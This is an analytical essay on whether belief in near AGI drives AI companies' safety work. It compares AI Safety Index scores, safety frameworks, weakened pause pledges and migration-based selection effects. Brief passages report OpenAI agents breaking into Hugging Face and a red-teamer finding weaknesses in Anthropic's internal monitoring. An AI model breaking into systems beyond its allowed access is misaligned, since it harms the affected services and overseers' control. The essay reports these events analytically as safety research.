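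Z.ai was the only company to say how many people work on safety. It reported more than ten technical staff in a "Safety Center" that deals with immediate product problems, such as users tricking a model into breaking its rules. Zixuan Li, a manager at the company, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* that 100 to 200 people train its models. The safety staff would equal at least 5% to 10% of that core team, which is more than you would expect from a count of zero papers.

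### What the scores miss

The Index relies mainly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. This may lower Chinese companies' scores more than others', because although they must satisfy regulators before launching a chatbot, they have had less reason to publish voluntary commitments. DeepSeek may not be free to discuss its work publicly, since Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told it not to talk to the media without approval.

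Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for national differences by giving the graders notes on Chinese law, and the panel included the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi. The institute also said that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation, so the graders gave some credit for work that the law requires. Chinese regulation does not explain why xAI and Mistral, the two lowest scorers outside China, disclosed little.

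A more awkward problem is that the Index partly measures belief, which builds in some correlation between belief and score. Companies gain credit when their leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risk, and when they endorse an October 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute itself organised, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company whose founder thinks AGI is a fantasy starts at a disadvantage, however carefully it tests its products.

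The Index can also miss safety work because it covers only each company's current flagship model. It found no independent review of any of the nine companies' safety evaluations. But by May 2026, METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, had reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports, and one of its staff had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

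Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the narrower question of what companies' published safety frameworks commit them to do. In these documents, a company says which dangerous abilities it will look for and how it will respond. The team scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

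This is only a partial check on the Index, because Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Index's grades on frameworks. It also covers only companies that have a framework. None of the twelve companies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Chinese. MiniMax, Mistral and Z.ai had all agreed to the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them in late 2025 as not having published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in mid-2026.

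### Belief compared with effort

The five companies whose leaders describe very powerful AI as near or settled averaged 1.78 on the Index. The three Chinese companies, which want AGI but give no date, averaged 0.74, and Mistral, the sceptic, scored 0.33. One would expect this order if belief in near AGI led to safety work.

Belief in AGI almost coincides with country. The five companies in the top group are all American except Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent, and the Chinese companies are all in the middle group. Other differences between the United States and China, such as money, chips or law, could therefore produce the same averages. Scores also differ more within the top group than between the groups, with Anthropic scoring four times as high as xAI.

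The gap between American and Chinese companies also appears much wider in preparing for future dangers than in handling present ones. With letter grades converted into points, the five companies in the top group averaged about 1.8 for risk assessment, while the three Chinese companies averaged 0. For current harms, the averages were about 1.5 and 1.4. Part of this near-tie comes from accidents and scandals at companies with hundreds of millions of users. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if the Chinese companies mostly do the safety work that Chinese regulators ask for.

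None of the 37 indicators measures the share of a company's budget or computing power that goes to safety. That share would be the best measure of safety effort, because Google can fund more safety papers than Mistral without giving safety a higher priority.

### Companies that break the pattern

xAI is the hardest case for the idea that belief leads to safety work. In 2026 Musk told a courtroom that AI "could kill us all", and he has given such warnings since 2014. He appears to hold most of the beliefs that should make someone spend on safety. Yet the graders found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no published safety papers. The company did test Grok 4.1 for biological and cyber abilities using standard benchmarks, and it has a framework, but nothing in it ties a failed test to a decision about release.

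DeepSeek is similar, though its leaders say less about danger. Chen Deli, one of its researchers, told a state-backed conference in 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. His main concern was job losses, which alignment research wouldn't address.

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement against superintelligence in October 2025 while his company was pursuing AGI. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping AGI safe but has not published it because the field is changing quickly and many uncertainties remain. It also said it logs its staff's use of its models and monitors suspicious outputs in real time. The count of zero papers may slightly understate Z.ai's work, since some of its researchers are also at Tsinghua University and may publish under the university's name.

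Meta is the best evidence that a change of belief can affect safety effort. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was one of the best-known critics of fears about extinction from AI. He left in November 2025, after a reorganisation that put Wang in charge of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In April 2026 Meta published a new framework that added loss of control to its list of risks. Meta also had eight outside groups help test or assess its Muse Spark model, and judged that without safeguards the model would pose a high risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index.

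New laws in California and Europe were also pushing Meta to publish more at the time, so Wang's arrival may not be the only reason it did. The new framework also weakened an important commitment. Meta had promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold, but it now promises to "develop with mitigations".

Among the sceptics, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that AI's biggest near-term danger is its influence on how people think and vote. In February 2026 he called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". Mistral's model did badly on general safety benchmarks, although a company with that view might be expected to test thoroughly for ordinary harms. The Index records no published tests of the model for biological or cyber risks.

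Cohere is a better candidate. It sells AI mainly to businesses, and its framework focuses on harms that could arise in that setting. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework on how well it would manage catastrophic risks, so the 8% score is weak evidence of how carefully Cohere tests for insecure code or discriminatory decisions. An evaluation of ordinary product safety could rank Cohere well above companies that talk far more about AGI. Meta, for example, received a D− for current harms partly because of a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

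### Shorter timelines, weaker promises

Studying how a company changes over time avoids the problem of comparing countries. Most clearly, the leading companies have weakened their promises to pause. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay only in some circumstances, which depend partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that pausing alone could be counterproductive if less careful companies carried on.

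In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development on hold if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed this to "may" in the second version and dropped the commitment in the third. OpenAI now says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the system of voluntary commitments has begun to weaken before governments have built a durable replacement.

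This fits the mechanism in which belief in near AGI makes people hurry, since Anthropic weakened its promise to stop as Amodei's warnings grew sharper. But such a promise is only one kind of safety effort, and Anthropic's published safety papers rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. OpenAI's count went from 12 to 9 and Google DeepMind's from 11 to 9. Those changes are too small to mean much, especially since the Future of Life Institute took over the count from another researcher in mid-2025. The same belief may lead a company both to study the danger more and to refuse to slow down.

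### Are Chinese companies fast followers on safety?

Martin Chorzempa thinks China produces little AI safety work because its AI companies expect American ones to solve the hardest problems first. He told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot name AGI as their goal, and that other companies talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement. He calls himself "an outlier" for taking these ambitions so seriously.

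There is good evidence that Chinese companies follow American ones in general. Li told The Cognitive Revolution that Z.ai's staff learn from American social media every day and need to sense what competitors are doing. Z.ai shifted its focus from chat to coding in 2025 after seeing how useful American coding tools had become. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at the AGI-Next summit said American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's, which forces Chinese companies to concentrate on current projects.

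Evidence that Chinese companies are deliberately leaving *alignment* to the Americans is much weaker. Li had studied alignment at MIT and said it was "not very relevant" to his current work, but he manages products and partnerships. Chorzempa is describing the companies' view secondhand, and none of the Chinese leaders quoted here has expressed it. One of the Index's graders offered a different explanation, calling Z.ai's reliance on government guidance "complete passivity", which would mean Z.ai is waiting for the Chinese government rather than American companies. Alibaba fits neither explanation fully, since it has published a few safety papers and disclosed signs of misalignment in its models more openly than other Chinese companies.

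The lack of safety papers may also be due to companies being behind their competitors rather than being Chinese. xAI and Mistral, which are not Chinese, have published none either. A company struggling to catch up has less money to spare and more reason to think that someone else will find safety problems first.

Some evidence could settle the matter:

- Hiring plans or budgets that put off alignment work until American methods became available would support Chorzempa directly.
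- Chinese model reports that regularly adopted American safety methods a few months after publication would also support him. If the companies ignored those methods, they would be neglecting alignment rather than borrowing it.
- If American companies stopped publishing their methods, a fast follower that cared about alignment would have to start its own research. An indifferent company would change nothing.
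- Original alignment research at DeepSeek or Moonshot, begun before any American equivalent, would count against him.

Some safety methods would also be easier to borrow than others. Anyone can read a paper on how to detect deception in a model. But American companies also monitor how people use their models, and a Chinese company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't do that when the model runs on other people's computers. A company that waited to borrow American safeguards could find that many of them don't fit the way it releases its products.

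### Employees and leaders

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, the letter asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies. Five days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324.

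The letter is weaker evidence of a split between staff and leaders than it first appears. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and employees need little courage to sign a letter their boss has signed. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* also quotes a sympathetic statement from OpenAI, which said the world might one day need to pace AI's advance. The request was mild enough to suit both people who want a slowdown now and people who expect never to need one.

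It does suggest that many people inside these companies think slowing down could become necessary and doubt that companies can arrange a slowdown by themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing regardless of what the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. The same incentive can also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises.

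The date also matters because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the break-in had affected him "viscerally" and made OpenAI pause its own training. An accident like this can change behaviour faster than a revised forecast can.

An earlier letter is better evidence of disagreement within companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The signatories were asking their employers to turn down a customer, since Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

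To separate the views of staff from those of leaders properly, a researcher would need the share of employees at each company who signed the petition, broken down by safety teams, product teams and managers. If xAI's engineers were as worried as Anthropic's, the gap in safety work between the two companies would be due more to their leaders than to their employees' beliefs. The absence of Chinese employees is very weak evidence about their views, because the petition was addressed to the American government.

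### Customers, investors and law

Businesses will pay for safety they can use now, such as a coding assistant that doesn't delete their files, but they gain little by paying for research on models that don't exist yet. Li said Z.ai stopped treating chat as a top priority because people pay for coding but not chat. The company often releases models within hours of finishing training, according to the podcast's introduction, which leaves almost no time for outside testing. A large customer can also punish a company for limiting how its models are used. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

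Investors have so far funded ambitious AI companies without asking for much safety work. In January 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised over $1 billion in Hong Kong, and MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day. Zhang had signed a statement against superintelligence three months earlier, but this evidently did not deter Z.ai's investors, who may have doubted that it would change anything. The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will help offset this pressure by damaging the reputations of careless companies, but xAI's fall from fourth to seventh shows that a company can tolerate a poor ranking.

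The evidence is mixed on whether unusual ownership protects safety work from investors. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic can gradually gain the power to choose most of its board, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Those two companies lead the Index, but Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary profit-seeking company, is close behind. Anthropic's trustees also did not prevent it from dropping its promise to pause. In May 2024, xAI gave up its legal status as a benefit corporation, which had committed it to having a positive effect on society.

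California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers, whatever their leaders believe about AGI, to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risks when they release a new model. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. These laws could make sceptical companies do some of the work that worried ones now do voluntarily, and future versions of the Index may then show a weaker link between belief and testing.

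Chinese law requires AI developers to address ordinary harms whether or not they expect AGI. They must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators, who can fine them up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or take a product off the market. As of June 2026, no binding national rule required tests for frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. A Chinese company that follows the law closely may therefore have tested its chatbot thoroughly for banned text without ever checking whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

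## Why countries differ: selection effects and rival explanations

National averages can differ even if where researchers live has no effect on what they think. People who already believe in AGI may be more likely to emigrate, to join particular employers or to appear in a survey. These selection effects could account for some of the apparent influence of a country's chips, government or culture.

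### Who migrates

Suppose two countries each have 100 AI researchers, and 30 in each believe AGI is near. Then 12 of the believers (40%) and 7 of the others (10%) move from the first country to the second, and nobody changes their mind. The first country now has 81 researchers, of whom 18 (22%) believe AGI is near. The second has 119, of whom 42 (35%) do.

The gap disappears if researchers are grouped by where they took their first degree, because 30 of the 100 people educated in each country are still believers. The AI Impacts surveys group respondents this way, so migration alone can't explain why those educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those educated in North America.

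Emigration could explain part of that gap if surveys reach emigrants more easily than people who stay at home. The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers implies that roughly seven in ten respondents with Asian first degrees worked outside Asia. If the same share of the first country's surveyed graduates in the example worked abroad, 51% of those surveyed graduates would be believers, compared with 30% of the second country's. The actual surveys found a gap in the same direction.

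Now suppose that one in six believers works on safety and nobody else does. The second country then has seven safety researchers and the first has three, which is also a smaller share of its total. Someone who compared the survey with the job counts would find less safety work in the country whose graduates are more likely to believe, and might conclude that belief discourages safety work, although in this example belief is its only cause. The real figures show the same pattern. People educated in Asia give earlier forecasts, but North America has a higher rate of safety papers.

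The weak point is the assumption that believers are four times as likely to emigrate. None of the surveys described here compares emigrants' beliefs with those of people who stayed. Many researchers also leave to start a doctorate, probably before they have firm views on AGI.

The number of people who move is much better documented. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures from two studies of NeurIPS authors. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference. The table combines these results with a 2022 figure from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

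| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly 50% | 50% |
| Based in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Based in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, based in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| Of those based in the United States, with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | 35% |

By 2025, authors at American institutions were about as likely to have earned their first degree in China as in the United States. A count of American safety papers therefore includes a good deal of work by people whom the forecasting surveys would class as Asian.

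If selection explains the gap, the gap should shrink when fewer graduates live abroad. In the table's example, if only 32% of the first country's surveyed graduates lived abroad, and the shares of believers among emigrants and stayers stayed the same, 35% of all its surveyed graduates would be believers. Their lead over the second country's graduates would shrink from 21 percentage points to about five. The real regional gap probably did narrow between 2016 and 2023, but this is only weak support for the selection explanation because timelines also shortened everywhere. A new survey that separated Chinese-educated researchers in China from those in America would be far more informative.

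Established Chinese researchers in the United States rarely move back to China. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-educated researchers who were working in the United States in 2019, and found 87 still there and ten in China. Most of the change comes from younger people who never left, though returning has become more common. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone home by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

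Some researchers who returned to China are committed to AGI. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding Moonshot AI in Beijing. Chinese companies also do not need people trained abroad to pursue AGI, since none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

Migration data for other countries are more limited. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks people who write AI papers or invent AI technology, but leaves out China. In 2025 India had the largest net loss, averaging 16.9 people. If that is a monthly figure, India lost about 200 people a year, less than half a percent of its 50,460 authors and inventors. Canada (−7.1) and Germany (−2.4) also lost people, while Britain gained a few (+5.2). The American net gain fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Flows this small would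 take many years to change a country's average expectations, so any large effect of migration must come mostly from earlier moves.

### Who joins which employer

Researchers also sort themselves within a country. Lab staff told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier labs. Participants generally thought colleagues at similar institutions shared their views. The four people who had left frontier labs were more divided than current staff on whether there was a clear path to automating AI research. If believers join and doubters leave, a lab's average belief can rise without anyone changing their mind, though four people are too few to show that this happens.

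Labs may also persuade their staff to expect AGI. According to one lab researcher, even people who don't believe in AGI join the discussions of self-improvement that lab leaders encourage. To separate persuasion from selection, researchers would need to survey the same people about AGI before they joined a lab and again a few years later.

Career records show that many researchers could have sorted themselves into companies or universities according to whether they expect AGI. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in America, 41 now work for companies and 40 are professors, and many moved from universities to companies after 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang didn't ask why they moved, and a much higher salary would also attract researchers who are sceptical about AGI.

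Sorting between employers can create a national difference only if countries have different mixes of employers. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced about 24% of American AI publications in 2024 and 18% of Chinese ones. Suppose 60% of company researchers and 20% of other researchers in both countries were believers in AGI. The national averages would then be about 30% in the United States and 27% in China, a small gap. But publications are a poor guide to how many people work at frontier labs, because those labs publish less and less of their work, so the true effect could be larger.

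### Who is sampled

That secrecy also affects the forecasting surveys, which recruit people through their conference papers. The Economist notes that America's leading researchers are increasingly concentrated in secretive labs, while Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. China's preference for open models may also encourage publication. A survey of conference authors would miss many of the Americans most likely to expect AGI soon, so its average forecast for North America would be later than the true average among researchers there.

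The people who build frontier models seem to differ from those who present at conferences. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, well below the 35% of America-based NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI list included marketing and design staff.

Non-response adds to the problem because industry researchers were less likely to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If enough lab staff were missing, American researchers as a whole might expect AGI as early as Asian-educated ones do. Sampling could therefore create some of the apparent mismatch between a country's AGI expectations and its safety work, though it can't affect how much safety work the country does.

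### How the safety field recruited

The safety field recruited through institutions mostly in America and Britain. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that several overlapping groups merged into a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members were interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

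Ahmed and colleagues identify four activities that sustained this community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary American computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI), finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. Each step selects people who are already interested and gives them new reasons to believe in that risk.

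Donors helped this community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable venture of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants to many of the community's organisations. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing, so it did not depend on any one donor.

Fellowships help people who are interested in AI safety get jobs in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for the MATS training programme, reports that the programme had trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Fellows work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, and receive a $15,000 stipend, housing and a computing budget. The 80% figure doesn't show how many alumni would have found such work anyway. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect.

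Other writers agree that the field is insular, but disagree about how much this matters. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building a separate intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says fellowships train junior researchers effectively but reflect the field's narrow range of methods. Grants have also favoured technical alignment over research on how people use AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) objects that Ahmed and colleagues describe the community's reliance on trust and reputation without proposing minimum standards for its research.

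AI safety researchers may also not form a single community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts and finds the field more divided than outsiders might think. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story of a misaligned AI taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some also called the field too insular and said it needed more independent thought. But McLean approached only people who took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews can't show how much the field disagrees about how seriously to take that risk.

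*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a much broader conception of the field that includes any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Ahmed and colleagues describe only one part of AI safety under that definition. Their account also fits the field's early years better than its recent growth, which came mostly from researchers outside the specialist organisations.

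Recruitment helps explain why countries whose researchers hold similar beliefs do different amounts of safety work. A student in Beijing who is as worried about AGI as one in Berkeley has had fewer campus groups, fellowships and specialist employers to help them start a career in safety.

### Chip shortages

Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than American ones, so they are badly placed to build AGI first if it depends mainly on AI writing better AI in huge data centres. Qian argues that this gives Chinese researchers a reason to favour theories in which AGI needs robots and physical experience, which would make China's factories an advantage. Such theories also imply a longer wait, which would give China time to improve its chips.

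Investment has gone in the same direction. Local governments have funded training camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, and Ant Group presented its open model for controlling robots as a step towards AGI. Qian thinks that the shortage, official priorities and sincere conviction probably developed together, and does not claim that the shortage alone created these beliefs.

DeepSeek is a difficult case for this explanation because Liang Wenfeng is short of chips but still holds a theory that requires them, and he expects embodied AI to come last. The explanation also cannot account for the survey gap, since the embodied view should lead to later forecasts.

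A shortage of chips could also reduce safety work directly, because experiments on large models need computing power that a company might prefer to use for its next product. But reading alignment papers and writing an evaluation plan take very little computing power, so the shortage doesn't explain why some Chinese companies publish no safety work.

### What the state asks for

Governments can direct safety work without changing anyone's beliefs about AGI. China's rules on what chatbots may say lead companies to hire people and build tests to comply, which would help explain these companies' uneven scores in the AI Safety Index.

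The Chinese state also has a larger direct role in research. Government institutions produced 25% of China's AI publications in 2024, compared with at most 13% of America's. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories use the language of AI+ to justify research on AGI, and academics have similarly published reports on how AGI could help manufacturing and public data management. A laboratory that must present AGI as useful to industry may find it harder to ask for money to study how AGI could go wrong.

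China's official priorities come partly from a different starting point. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans judge each new AI development by whether it means AGI is close, while China's leaders assess the evidence without that conclusion in mind. He said Chinese leaders care about AI more than any other technology, but see it as something that enables many industries.

However, Chinese research on frontier safety grew quickly without a binding national rule on frontier risks, so researchers were not just responding to government requirements. State demand better explains what Chinese companies test than what university scientists choose to study.

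### Censorship and careers

People may hold beliefs that they can't safely express. But there is little evidence on Chinese censorship of AGI research, and the *Qiushi* article and Liu Shengyu's essay show that people can publish serious fears about AI, at least when they don't criticise China. People can also stay silent for reasons unrelated to censorship, as when companies automate programming without calling it recursive self-improvement.

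Career pressure is easier to document, and it also exists outside China. Some academics fear ridicule and lost funding, and Chinese researchers in America have additional reasons for caution. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Economist reports that some Chinese researchers feel they have to explain at American AI conferences that they are not corporate spies. These researchers might avoid politically sensitive subjects such as military AI or cooperation with China, although neither source covers this.

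### Science fiction and culture

Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West were deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when they were young, such as Iain M. Banks's novels about a society run by benevolent machines. Schneider called this "sort of a hot take". It plausibly explains some founders' ambitions, but nobody quoted here has compared the reading habits of people who expect AGI with those of people who don't.

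The best direct comparison of attitudes has little to do with researchers. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to judge short descriptions of what AI might do within ten years. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but not because they ignored risk. They gave risks and benefits almost equal weight in their overall judgements, while the Germans gave benefits about twice as much weight as risks.

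The samples were small and recruited for convenience, so they can't represent either country. Brauner and colleagues also cite a survey of 20 countries by S. Wang (2025), which found that people's views of AI depended mainly on characteristics such as age, sex and education. AI researchers are usually young and highly educated everywhere, so they should differ less between countries than the general public does. Culture also changes too slowly to explain why Chinese developers began talking openly about recursive self-improvement within a few months in 2026.

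### Private money

Long-term projects need funders who are willing to wait. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion invested in China. In the United States, a founder who promises to build AGI can raise enough to hire hundreds of people who also expect it. American donors have also funded safety organisations whose work has no commercial market.

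The investment figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which invest both for profit and to advance state priorities. By one estimate, these funds invested $912 billion across all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. They could also finance a long-term bet, but only if officials were willing to support it.

The contrast is clearer among nonprofit organisations, which produced about 2% of Chinese AI publications in 2024 and at least 11% of American ones. They work on many subjects besides safety, but they can employ people whose research has no customer or official sponsor.

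Private wealth makes unusual projects possible, and some of those projects are attempts to build AGI as fast as possible. Wealth therefore doesn't guarantee safety work, as xAI shows. Safety work can also be funded without it, since Britain pays for the largest specialist safety institute mostly with public money.

### Telling the explanations apart

The next table gives each explanation's most plausible role and an observation that selection could not easily produce. Most of these observations involve tracking the same people over time, because selection changes who is in a group without changing anyone's mind.

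| Explanation | What it could explain | Observation that would separate it from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shortages | Mainly beliefs about the route to AGI | Researchers turn from robots to software after their company gets more chips |
| State demand | Mainly safety work | A laboratory's existing staff change topics soon after a new rule or grant |
| Censorship and careers | Stated beliefs and some choices of topic | The same people give different answers in public and in private |
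| Science fiction and culture | Beliefs | First-year students in two countries already differ, before any have emigrated or chosen an employer |
| Private money | Both | Existing staff take up long-term or safety projects after new funding arrives |

The censorship test is the hardest to run, because people who fear the consequences may not trust a promise of anonymity. A list experiment avoids the need for that trust. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "AI could escape human control". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.6, about half the respondents agree with the extra statement, but nobody has revealed their own view. If a much smaller share of another group agrees when asked directly, that would suggest people are hiding their beliefs.

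Two of the selection effects, migration and sorting between employers, could affect both beliefs and safety work. Sampling affects only measured beliefs, and recruitment into the field mainly affects safety work. Sampling is the best-supported explanation of the forecasting results, because the surveys are known to miss many people at frontier labs. For safety work, the best-supported explanations are recruitment, state demand and private money, all of which determine who can get paid to do it.

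One of these causes can also produce another. American investors fund the jobs that draw believers in AGI out of universities and across borders, so funding may cause some of the selection. An analyst who adjusted national figures for migration would then also remove part of the effect of funding, and so underestimate it.
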